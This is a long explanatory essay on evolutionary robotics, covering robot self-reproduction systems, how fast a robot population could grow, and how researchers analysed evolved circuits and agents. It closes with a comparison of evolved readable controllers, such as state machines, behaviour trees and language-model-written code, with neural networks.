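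The team then simulated damage that had not occurred in training. They cut the legs in new places, removed two diagonally opposite legs or three legs at once, and disabled motors while leaving the limb attached. In most cases, the transformer moved the robot further than the ordinary walking controller did. The robot could therefore handle some unfamiliar injuries with exactly the same controller that inspectors could have tested before anyone took it outdoors. Such a test would be much less informative if the controller kept learning.

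A severed module can roll by itself, but it can't reattach itself, because people bolt the modules together. Northwestern University also said, however, that a lost leg can roll home and "rejoin its team", and VICE repeated that modules might rejoin the larger robot. The robots can't rearrange their own bodies or make new modules either. Cutting a large robot into five pieces produces five small robots with the same total number of modules.

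### How much of reproduction machines can do

For evolution to continue without people, something has to build new robots, and those robots have to inherit designs that vary. Engineers have demonstrated parts of this process separately for more than 20 years. Eiben and colleagues list the main systems up to 2019, and the table adds one from 2025.

| Year | System | What machines did | What people supplied | Inherited variation |
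|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lipson and Pollack's walking robots | evolved designs in simulation and printed the plastic bodies | motors and final assembly | yes, but only in simulation |
| 2005 | Zykov and colleagues' Molecubes | assembled a copy of themselves from cubes | finished cubes | no |
| 2012 | Long and colleagues' Tadro swimming robots | swam in tests that determined which designs reproduced | construction of every generation | yes |
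| 2015 | Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida's "mother" robot | stacked and glued cubes as each genotype specified | finished cubes and, in some experiments, help with assembly | yes |
| 2016 | Jelisavcic and colleagues' Robot Baby | met in an arena and combined their genotypes | construction of the offspring | yes |
| 2019 onwards | Autonomous Robot Evolution fabricator | printed body parts, added stored components and assembled the robot | processors, motors, sensors and batteries | yes |
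| 2025 | Columbia University's "robot metabolism" | joined modules into larger robots | finished modules | no |

The Molecubes came closest to the popular idea of a self-copying machine, but they could not evolve. They had no genotype, and each copy was identical to the original, so there was no variation for selection to act on. The Tadro robots' designs did vary and pass to the next generation, but building each generation by hand took days or weeks, which severely limited the number of generations and experiments.

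Iida's group automated more of the construction. The genotype was a list of building operations that a robot arm carried out. The offspring only had to move along the floor, needed an outside computer to do so, and could not build offspring of their own.

In the Robot Baby project, the robots shared an arena where they could meet and mate, and their offspring joined them there. In most earlier experiments, a program picked the parents and people tested the robots one at a time. In this project, encounters between robots were part of the evolutionary process, as in embodied evolution, but the offspring had new bodies as well as new controllers. The project was a proof of concept, and the robots still had no sensors.

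The Autonomous Robot Evolution project built a fabricator in Bristol that assembles robots, including their sensors, without human hands. This is the most complete reproduction system in the table, although the robots do not reproduce. A stationary machine builds them, and people restock its components. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, wrote that nobody had yet built a complete system in which robots evolve in the real world. He knew of two working fabricators, in Cambridge and Bristol, but of no working facility where new robots could learn to use their bodies. He expected fabricators, training facilities and test grounds to be combined within five to ten years, between 2026 and 2031.

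### What makes physical reproduction difficult

The hardest obstacle to overcome is still the parts that printers can't make. A fabricator depends on factories elsewhere for its motors and circuit boards, and those factories depend on mines, chemical plants and many other suppliers.

Assembly imposes limits that do not show up in simulation. A printer may not be able to make a part that overhangs too far, and a robot arm may not be able to reach the place where a wheel should go. Eiben suggests checking each genotype before construction and rejecting any that the equipment can't build or that would produce a useless robot, such as one without a battery. These checks save time and materials, but they also limit which designs can evolve, because a body that would work very well never reproduces if the arm can't assemble it.

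A new robot also has to learn to use a body that may not suit its inherited controller. Eiben proposes an infancy period for this learning. The period ends with a test, and only robots that pass may reproduce.

For a rough estimate, he assumes that building a robot takes 12 hours, installing a new controller takes ten seconds, and a test takes one minute. Trying 1,000 new bodies with one fabricator then takes about 501 days, whereas trying 1,000 controllers in an existing body takes less than one day. Evolution in simulation can discard thousands of bad bodies, but nearly every body that a physical system builds has to be useful.

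Eiben suggests letting a simulated and a physical population breed with each other. Both would use the same kind of genotype, so a physical robot could have one simulated parent. The simulated population would explore designs quickly, and the physical one would contribute designs that had worked in reality. This could save years, but designs shaped by errors in the simulator would also enter the physical population, and only tests on the built robots would reveal those errors.

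Even with these improvements, the robots would be far from useful. Eiben wrote in 2021 that most physical robots from such experiments had a few simple components, no sensors, and controllers that did not respond to their surroundings. Their usual task was to move across an empty floor. Before anyone could send an evolving population into a rainforest or a cave, the robots would need to combine many skills, and machines would have to assess their performance without human help.

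### Growing from parts, and copying in a dish

At Columbia, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and their colleagues built bar-shaped modules that can extend, contract and connect to each other with magnets. The modules joined into flat shapes and then into three-dimensional ones, and a finished robot could add another module to improve its movement. The researchers call this metabolism because the robot grows by using material from its surroundings or from other robots.

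Unlike the bolted metamachines, these robots can attach new parts to themselves. But people made those parts, which are finished modules with their own motors and electronics. No genotype passes from one robot to another. The work therefore makes self-repair and growth more plausible, but adds little to the evidence that robots could evolve without people.

Xenobots, small clumps of living frog embryo cells that people arrange into computer-designed shapes, are the nearest thing to a machine that reproduces without a factory. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes how researchers dealt with the reality gap for robots made of living tissue. They added noise to the simulated control systems and discarded designs that failed under the noise. They then built some of the remaining designs, compared them with the predictions, and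 used the differences to constrain the next round of simulation. This combines Jakobi's idea with the logic of the transferability method.

In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that such clumps could make more of themselves. As they swam around a dish of loose frog cells, they pushed cells into piles, and some piles grew into new swimming clumps. C-shaped parents designed by an evolutionary algorithm gathered cells better than round ones, so reproduction lasted for more generations.

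People still supplied the loose cells, and the process stopped when they didn't. Somebody also had to cut the C shape by hand. The offspring didn't inherit it and grew into ordinary round clumps, so selection in the dish could not build on that improvement. Unlike robots, xenobots are made of cells that already contain their own machinery and energy supply, so their success is little evidence of how soon a robot could find or make a motor.

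### How long a million robots would take

The locust plague that Eiben and colleagues fear would require an enormous number of robots, and a single fabricator makes robots slowly. Suppose it finishes one every ten minutes, day and night, without breaking down or running out of parts. That is 72 times as fast as Eiben's estimate of 12 hours per robot.

1,000,000 robots × 10 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes

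10,000,000 / (60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 19 years

At 12 hours per robot, the same million would take about 1,370 years.

Robots also wear out. At ten minutes each, the fabricator makes 52,560 robots a year. If each robot lasts two years, the population stops growing at about 105,000, because robots then wear out as fast as the fabricator replaces them. The population would reach a million only if robots lasted at least 19 years.

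More fabricators would shorten the wait in proportion. A company with 100 of them could make a million robots in about ten weeks. Growth would be fast but still under control, because the company would have to decide to build the fabricators, pay for them and keep them supplied.

The result changes much more if fabricators can make fabricators. Suppose there is one to start with, and each fabricator builds another every 30 days. After ten rounds, or 300 days, there are 1,024, and together they can make a million robots in a week. If each robot could build another in ten minutes, their number would pass a million after 20 doublings, or three hours and 20 minutes. Even at 12 hours per robot, it would take only ten days. Whether reproduction depends on a central facility therefore matters far more than how fast that facility works, which is one reason Eiben wants to keep reproduction centralized.

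Both of the faster scenarios assume an unlimited supply of parts, and no existing system comes near that. A million five-module metamachines would need five million motors and as many batteries and circuit boards. As long as people make and deliver these parts, the population can grow only as fast as the parts arrive. To escape that limit, robots would have to take over the supply chain as well as the assembly, or evolve to work with parts they could find, such as motors from discarded machines.

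## What researchers found when they took evolved designs apart

Robots that evolved to use whatever parts they found would be hard to inspect, because an evolved design can depend on properties of its parts that catalogues don't list. Researchers learned this by taking apart evolved electronic circuits, which are much simpler than robots. Others have analysed evolved neural networks. The work is slow, so the evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the explanations range from almost complete to barely started.

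### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the most famous case. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it impossible. The chip's cells responded within five nanoseconds, while the slower tone took a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long.

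The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. It had 64 by 64 cells, but evolution could use only a 10 by 10 corner. Each genotype was an 1,800-bit string that configured this corner. A computer loaded each of 50 genotypes onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took none of Thompson's time, and he worked on another project while it continued.

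Each cell of such a chip is a group of transistors whose voltage can vary continuously, but engineers follow strict design rules that let them treat the cell as a logic gate that outputs either 0 or 1. The evolutionary process did not follow these rules, and it tested every design on the chip itself, so any physical effect that raised the score could become part of the design.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value and tested the circuit again. If the circuit performed worse, the program undid the change. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. Some cells had too little influence for the test to detect, but fixing all of them together made the circuit perform noticeably worse. Thompson therefore also watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

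Thompson concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells. But some of the cells mattered even though no connected path led from them to the output. Holding one of these cells constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. The circuit could measure time only through the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

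He then moved the design to another corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

### What the later analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much of how the circuit worked, although it became famous as a machine that nobody understood. Christ's College, Cambridge's *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, for example, reports that the team "couldn't figure out how the system worked", which leaves out what the analysis explained.

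The researchers first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, drew the corresponding diagram and divided it into parts A, B and C. This assumption was wrong in general, because the circuit had many feedback loops and no clock to control them, but it held whenever the input was high. A high input fixed the outputs of certain gates regardless of their other inputs. This broke every loop in parts A and B, which stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which contained the output, also stayed constant. The output could change only during the 200 nanoseconds after the input dropped.

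The circuit's input stays high for 500 microseconds in the slow tone and 50 in the fast one, and its output depended on that length of time even though the whole circuit seemed inactive while the input was high. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity by measuring the power consumption, which fell to its resting level, and by monitoring at least one signal in every loop. They also built a detector out of two spare cells to catch pulses too short to observe from outside. They found no activity. They then simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked, which suggested that the timing relied on a physical property of the original kind of chip.

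The records of the evolutionary run gave them a better clue. They found the first ancestor whose output depended on the length of a pulse. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted, whereas its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower one. The logic diagrams of the two circuits were identical. Part A of the final circuit contained similar oscillations, and the researchers could now describe most of the mechanism:

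1. While the input is high, something in the chip changes slowly, although the logic is frozen.
2. When the input drops, this change affects how part A starts to oscillate.
3. Parts B and C convert the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation into a high or low output.
4. A loop in part C holds that output steady until the next pulse ends.

The analysis also explained why the unconnected cells mattered. They lay on or beside the paths that carried signals out of part A, where tiny delays were crucial. Changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

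Step 1 remained unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out heating and circulating signals, and guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip was slowly charging or discharging.

Although the researchers could only partly explain the circuit, they could assess whether it would keep working over time. Some simple systems behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, which a half-second fitness test would almost certainly miss. But this circuit returned to the same frozen state whenever the input went high, at least 1,000 times a second, so faults were very unlikely to build up. The partial explanation therefore gave better evidence about long-term behaviour than the trials did. It didn't show that the circuit would work as well on other hardware, and the circuit performed worse on another chip of the same model.

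### The same kind of experiment on modern chips

For years hardly anyone could repeat such experiments, because the manufacturer had stopped making Thompson's chip and the makers of later ones kept the format of their configuration files secret. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) repeated an earlier experiment of Thompson's, in which a circuit had to produce pulses at a set frequency. They used a cheap modern chip whose format other people had decoded.

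Evolution reached the maximum score within 100 generations. The score depended on how many times the voltage rose past a threshold in one second. The winning circuit produced the right number of rises, but without a steady rhythm. Its voltage stayed high except for irregular dips, and its frequency drifted by as much as 100 hertz.

Whitley and colleagues then loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third produced a very different frequency, around 30 kilohertz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency greatly until the output fell to zero, but the chip behaved normally again once it cooled.

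The team had also designed an oscillator by hand, again without a clock, and tried it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, or about 6 per cent. Working without a clock therefore makes a circuit depend somewhat on the individual chip, even when a person designs it. But the hand-made oscillator ran on all four chips, unlike the evolved one. The team left it to later work to explain how and why the evolved circuit depended on its chip.

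*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, a 2022 conference paper, reports evolving the tone discriminator itself on the same family of modern chips, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier attempts. Faster hardware produces more circuits to explain, but it does much less to speed up the probing and reasoning needed to explain them.

### An accidental radio

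Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator on it from ten transistors. The circuit had to produce a 25-kilohertz signal without capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the frequency. Rewarding only oscillation had failed in preliminary runs because random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

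Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators, but some other circuits earned high scores without oscillating steadily. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were stable enough to be scored as oscillations during the test's two-thousandths of a second. This result depended on both a flaw in the scoring and a source of radio waves that nobody had considered part of the experiment.

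The researchers noticed the problem when an oscilloscope showed weak output signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. In these circuits, the copper tracks of the board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms isolated the input. A test supported this explanation. When a person held a hand near the board, the output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose, and it fell again if the person was electrically earthed.

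Some circuits from earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. A simulation that treated the oscilloscope as a resistor also worked, which confirmed the explanation. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

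Bird and Layzell had much less success explaining the oscillators that worked as intended. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate. The programmable switches almost certainly played a part, but nobody could measure what was happening inside them.

These results are a reason to trust ordinary acceptance tests less. If a robot's controller relied on a signal present only in the test hall, it could pass every trial there and fail elsewhere. Repeating the trials there would not reveal the problem, but moving or unplugging nearby objects might.

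### An agent with 14 neurons

When an evolved design exists only in a simulation, the simulation's equations describe everything that can affect it. Beer used this advantage in the 2003 paper *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, which explains one simulated agent in 35 pages.

The agent slides left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, which it detects with seven distance sensors. Its network contains seven sensory neurons, five intermediate ones and two that drive its motors. Beer ran 14 versions of the experiment and analysed the best agent overall.

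A dynamical-systems explanation describes a system by a list of numbers, called its state, and by equations for how those numbers change. Here the state consists of 16 numbers, namely the activity of the 14 neurons and the horizontal and vertical position of the object relative to the agent. Each neuron follows an equation of the form

τ · ds/dt = −s + input from other neurons + input from its sensor, if it has one

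where s is the neuron's activity and τ determines how slowly it responds. The explanation need not assign a meaning such as "circle" to any neuron. It works out which states the system passes through, where it tends to settle and how the outcome changes with the object.

Beer first studied the agent's behavior by presenting shapes with some of the diamond's corners missing. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference, so the agent was responding mainly to width. Circles were 30 units wide and diamonds about 42. The agent caught most objects narrower than about 33 units, but it also caught some around 40 units wide. It had never encountered intermediate shapes during evolution.

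To explain this, Beer calculated how fast the agent would eventually move if the object stayed fixed at each point in its field of view. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves towards the object, regions where it moves away and a central region where it stops. The agent's neurons take time to respond, so it overshoots whenever it passes under the object and sweeps back and forth. With a circle, it passes under the object three times and stops at the fourth crossing, inside the central region. With a full-sized diamond, the region where it moves away is larger, so it leaves before it can stop.

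The top of the central region lies at a height of

y = m · w / 2

where w is the width of the object and m is the slope of one of the agent's lines of sight. The region therefore reaches higher as objects get wider. At a width of about 40 it reaches the third crossing, so the agent stops there and catches an object it should avoid.

If this explanation was right, even wider diamonds should trap the agent at the second crossing, and still wider ones at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both effects, the former at widths of about 48 to 55 and the latter from about 59. The formula also predicted fairly accurately the widths at which they began. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because nobody had selected the agent for its behaviour with such objects, and someone who had only watched it work would have had little reason to expect it to catch them.

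The analysis also identified a failure that ordinary testing would rarely produce. The agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. But if a diamond starts exactly above the agent's centre, the agent cannot avoid catching it, because its body and network are perfectly symmetrical and nothing makes it move left rather than right. A random trial is very unlikely to start this way, but anyone who knows about the symmetry can predict the failure without running a trial.

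Beer's analysis had limits even in this simple case. Testing ten values for each of the 16 numbers would take 10¹⁶ trials, so he had to search for a few combinations of variables that made the pattern visible. He also set aside one intermediate neuron as unimportant for most purposes, although removing it reduced the agent's success with circles from 95 to 89 per cent. He could not find a moment at which the agent decided. When he swapped a circle for a diamond in mid-fall, the agent's commitment to catching it came and went until very late, so an overseer could not have relied on an early internal sign of what this agent was going to do.

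In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark treats the work as a showpiece, a sample of the understanding that researchers who use this approach "may realistically hope to achieve". That standard is hard to meet for anyone who has to inspect a large controller, or a new one every generation.

### An antenna that needed only measuring

People can sometimes do without this kind of explanation. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas whose shape had evolved in a computer. Each antenna looked like a short piece of wire bent at odd angles. The evolutionary program scored simulated shapes by how well they would send and receive signals. Engineers built the winning design and measured it before it flew, so they did not need to know what each bend was for.

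This was a reasonable way to accept an antenna, because the physics of radio waves is well understood and a simulator can predict how a given wire will perform even if nobody can explain simply why its shape is good. An antenna also has no memory and takes no actions, so engineers can measure it across the frequencies and directions that matter. A robot's response may depend on everything that has happened to it since it started up, so engineers can test only the simplest controllers as thoroughly.

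### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, gives a reason to doubt that evolution naturally produces tangled designs, even though the circuits might suggest it does. It compares small networks that each draw a single picture. People had bred some of them by choosing the pictures they liked from each generation. The researchers trained others to draw the same pictures, using gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error.

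Researchers can display what each neuron in this kind of network contributes as a separate picture. The bred and trained networks produced the same output, but the bred ones were much more cleanly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* describes the trained ones as "fractured" and "entangled". A network that draws a symmetrical face is fractured if it constructs the left and right eyes separately instead of using one rule for both, and entangled if adjusting an eye also distorts the mouth. A network with neither problem would be easier to explain, and easier to correct without causing damage elsewhere.

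Nobody could detect the difference by looking at the finished pictures. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) takes up the hypothesis and argues more generally that two networks can be indistinguishable by observation but respond differently to interventions. Judging an evolved design only by its observable behaviour has the same weakness, which is why Thompson, Layzell and Beer had to interfere with their designs as well as watch them.

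The comparison doesn't show that evolution is better than gradient descent at producing orderly networks, because the difference in goals could also explain the result. People bred the evolved networks by following their taste, with no fixed target, while the trained networks had to match a given picture. A fairer test for robotics would evolve networks towards a fixed score, as most experimenters do, and compare those with trained ones. The networks were also tiny and each drew only one picture, whereas the hypothesis is meant to cover large models.

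### Why some evolved designs are easier to explain

Beer's agent was much easier to explain than the oscillators on Layzell's board, but evolution produced both, so evolution alone can't account for the difference. Size matters, since Beer could not have drawn useful maps of a network with thousands of neurons. But the oscillators had only ten transistors, fewer parts than the agent had neurons, and the people who built them still could not explain them.

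The medium mattered more. Beer had every equation and could freeze the agent, copy it or remove a neuron without disturbing anything else. When Thompson and Layzell routed a signal out of their circuit to observe it, they sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they wanted to study. An evolved robot would usually combine both situations. Its controller is likely to be a program on an ordinary digital computer, which an inspector can copy and test, but its motors, joints and sensors have physical quirks that the program may have come to depend on.

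The selection pressures a design evolved under also affect what an inspector finds. Thompson suggests that his circuit's use of so few cells may not be an accident. The pressure to survive mutation can leave most of a fixed-length genotype unused. The same pressure filled the programs that Lehman and colleagues describe with useless code. In both cases, an inspector must first find the working part, which may be small.

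Breeders can also change what a design depends on by changing where they test it. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly, much as Jakobi's noise penalises gaits that rely on one kind of floor. Thompson later built such a set-up, which Whitley and colleagues say he named the "Evolvatron". Designs that pass such tests should have fewer hidden dependencies, although their workings could be just as strange.

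Experimenters can restrict evolution to designs that people can read. Bird and Layzell accept that such constraints make evolved circuits more transparent, but warn that they also remove the advantages of unconventional design. One evolved circuit used the tracks of its own board as an aerial, which ordinary engineering rules would have prevented. Those rules would have helped an experimenter who wanted an oscillator, but hindered one looking for new kinds of sensor.

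## Trials of evolved controllers that people can read

Explaining a design after it has evolved is slow and may leave gaps. Experimenters can avoid some of that work by letting evolution build controllers only in forms people can follow, such as a diagram with four boxes or a page of program code. This restriction excludes most of the controllers evolution could otherwise find, so the robots may perform worse. It also helps only if people can predict a robot's behaviour from the diagram or code, and researchers have tested this far less than performance.

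### State machines and behaviour trees

A finite-state machine is always in one of a small number of states. Each state makes the robot do one thing, and conditions determine when it switches to another state. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, give an example for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot:

- Attraction: move towards nearby robots. If the floor is black, switch to Stop.
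- Stop: stand still. If the floor is grey, switch to Attraction. On any floor, switch to Attraction with a probability of 0.25.

The robot checks these conditions ten times a second. On a black floor it stands still for four checks on average, moves for one and stops again. A reader can work out from the two lines that it will spend about 80 per cent of its time there at rest.

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches. As Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, explain, the program repeatedly sends a signal down from the top, and each node that the signal reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". Two common kinds of node direct the signal. A sequence activates its branches in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A selector activates its branches in order and stops at the first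 one that does not fail. Here is an invented tree with five nodes:

- Selector
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is a person within one metre?
    - Action: stop
  - Action: drive forward

Suppose the corridor is empty. The selector activates the sequence, which checks the condition. The condition fails, so the sequence fails without reaching "stop". The selector moves on to "drive forward", and the robot drives.

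Now suppose a person is standing half a metre ahead. The condition succeeds, so the sequence activates "stop", which returns "running". The sequence passes that result up to the selector. The selector doesn't try "drive forward" because its first branch has not failed, so the robot waits.

A mutation could swap the selector's two branches, putting "drive forward" first. That action always returns "running", so the selector never reaches the sequence, and the robot no longer stops for people. In a test arena with nobody in it, the mutant would earn the same score as its parent. But a reader can spot the fault without a trial, because a selector never reaches anything after an action that cannot fail.

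Ligot and colleagues found a harmless version of this fault in one experiment where the search program could put actions and conditions in any order. Many of the resulting trees began a branch with random exploration, which then continued until the end of the trial.

### Readable controllers against evolved networks

Much of the evidence on the drawbacks of readable controllers comes from AutoMoDe, a family of methods that build controllers from modules people have already written. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) introduced the first version, Vanilla, in *AutoMoDe*. It has six behaviours, including attraction and stop, and six conditions, such as the colour of the floor or the number of nearby robots. A controller can have at most four states, with at most four ways out of each.

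Vanilla was tested against EvoStick, which evolves a neural network with 24 inputs and two outputs, one for each wheel. In every generation, EvoStick keeps the best 20 of 100 networks and makes 80 new ones by adding random numbers to the 50 parameters of those it kept. Vanilla produced better robots on the two original tasks, gathering in one place and fetching items.

The 2015 paper repeated the comparison on five new tasks. Five doctoral students each defined a task for 20 e-pucks without knowing which design methods the study would include. Each automatic method could use 200,000 simulated trials per task. The team then ran the finished controllers, unchanged, ten times on real robots.

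| Task | Result on real robots |
|---|---|
| gather in a shelter with one entrance | Vanilla significantly better |
| spread out but stay connected | EvoStick better |
| cover the floor except for black areas | about equal |
| cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Vanilla significantly better |
| gather on a black circle near a light | Vanilla significantly better |

Vanilla was also significantly better over all five tasks combined. EvoStick had great difficulty with the reality gap in the three tasks that it clearly lost.

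Ligot and colleagues later compared EvoStick with Chocolate, an improved version of Vanilla, and with Maple, which builds behaviour trees from the same 12 modules. Each method produced ten controllers per task. When the robots had to gather on one of two black circles, the ranking reversed, with EvoStick best in simulation and worst in reality. In a fetching task, all three methods did about equally well in simulation, where EvoStick's robots drove in circles that passed through both the food and the nest. Its real robots drove in much smaller circles and tended to cluster near the light.

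Francesca and colleagues think that a very flexible controller can adapt to details of the simulator that do not exist in reality, and that a restricted one has fewer ways to do so. The two methods also search differently, since Vanilla draws state machines at random and discards those that perform worse, while EvoStick mutates the survivors. To test whether this mattered, they combined EvoStick's network with Vanilla's search method. They report that the combination never did better than EvoStick, so a better search method does not explain Vanilla's advantage.

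Vanilla does not strictly evolve its controllers, because no design inherits anything from another. Chocolate comes closer to evolution, since it draws new designs that resemble the surviving ones.

The results are weaker evidence about readability itself. People wrote Vanilla's modules and built obstacle avoidance into five of its six behaviours, whereas EvoStick evolved everything from random numbers. The advantage may come from using ready-made parts, whether or not anyone can read the result. Ligot and colleagues lean towards this view, because trees and state machines made from the same modules handled the move from simulation to reality about equally well. EvoStick is also a basic method, and *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* lists several more sophisticated ones. The five-task study also tested only one controller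 per method and task, so its ten runs show how reliably that controller worked, but not how good another controller produced the same way would be.

The students also designed controllers themselves, with four hours for each task. For one task they could program whatever they liked, and for another they had to use Vanilla's modules. They did better with the modules, which surprised them. When limited to the modules, they also beat Vanilla, but Chocolate beat them in a second study.

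Tighter restrictions did rule out a good strategy in the fetching task. Chocolate found controllers that searched only the grey floor and left the nest at once. Maple's trees could not express this strategy, because only one condition could end each action, and after 200,000 simulated trials Maple performed significantly worse. With only 5,000 trials, however, Maple performed significantly better, because it had far fewer designs to search. Counting only the choice of modules, there are roughly 6⁸ trees, or 1.7 million, and roughly 6²⁰ state machines, or almost four million billion. Somebody with expertise in robot swarms also has to create the modules before the search starts, as Hasselmann points out in a thesis on these methods.

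In 2018 Jones and colleagues used simpler parts, commands such as "move forward" and "turn left", to evolve behaviour trees for a swarm of small robots called Kilobots. They tested the trees on a foraging task in simulation and on real robots. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) says that the team preferred trees because a human observer can see how they work. Ligot and colleagues treat the result as initial evidence that evolved trees can control a real swarm. Jones's team later adapted the system to evolve trees on board a swarm of nine robots. A person overseeing such a swarm would have to keep reading new trees while the robots worked.

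### Decision trees, formulas and program code

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about sensor readings until it reaches an action. A tiny one might ask whether the left sensor reads more than 0.4, then turn right if it does and drive forward if it does not. Leonardo Custode and Giovanni Iacca developed a method that divides the design of such trees between evolution and learning, which Genetti (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*, describes and builds on. Evolution chooses the questions. Learning by trial and error then chooses the action at each end point, or leaf. Each leaf stores an estimate Q of how good each action is, and updates it after trying the action:

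new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q at the next leaf − old Q)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose "turn right" has a Q of 2, earns a reward of 1 and leads to a leaf whose best Q is 5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, its Q rises to 2.35. The genotype specifies only the tree's questions, so a reader can't tell which actions the robot will take until the learning has finished.

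The original method chose from a fixed list of actions, but *BASIL* (2025) notes that Custode and Iacca later extended it to continuous actions, such as motor speeds. Genetti mentions an earlier comparison which concluded that a readable model's weaker performance may be unacceptable if precision is critical, for example because late deliveries are expensive.

Genetic programming can evolve formulas by replacing or exchanging parts of them. A steering formula might be

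turn = 2 × (left sensor − right sensor)

and a mutation might replace "right sensor" with "speed". Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies For Reinforcement Learning By Genetic Programming*, used this technique to learn control formulas from existing records of a system's behaviour. They expect experts to understand such formulas only if something limits their complexity.

Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, evolved programs in the form of graphs, in which several steps can use the same earlier result. For example, a program could calculate the difference between two sensor readings once and use it for both wheels. The page that accompanies their code, *Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, describes the results on eight simulated control tasks as competitive.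 But in a follow-up, *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies* (2024), the same researchers warn that this kind of search can get stuck on mediocre designs and produce fragile ones. They propose collecting many different good programs instead of only the best.

Language models can now write the controller as ordinary program code. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write and revise Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. The most successful method gave the model statistics and descriptions of failed landings as well as scores. With about 45 calls to the model, this method's programs landed the spacecraft 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16 and 22 per cent for two methods that gave the model less information.

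A longer run of about 200 calls produced a program of 59 lines. The paper prints a simplified version, which divides the descent into three phases. In the middle phase it works like this:

1. If the craft is falling too fast, fire the main engine.
2. If it is off to one side and drifting further away, fire a side engine to push it back.
3. If it is tilted, fire a side engine to straighten it.
4. Otherwise, do nothing.

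A reader can question the order of these rules. The program brakes before it checks the tilt, so if the craft were lying on its side, the main engine would push it sideways instead of up. The full program has extra checks that may prevent this, and the reader knows to find out whether they do.

The 59-line program landed successfully in 70 per cent of trials. A neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, succeeded in 60 per cent after a similar amount of simulated practice. However, the program's average reward was only 144, compared with 214 for the network. A successful landing required at least 200 points, so if the program's success rate and average reward come from the same trials, its successes contributed at least 140 of the 144 points and its failures averaged fewer than 15. The network's failures could have been near misses.

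Guo and colleagues claim that the program is more reliable on safety-critical metrics, but they also say that evolved code tends to succeed decisively or fail completely. A safety inspector might prefer the way the network fails. The difference in success rates may also mean little, since it amounts to a single landing if each rate comes from ten trials, the number the researchers used to score a program.

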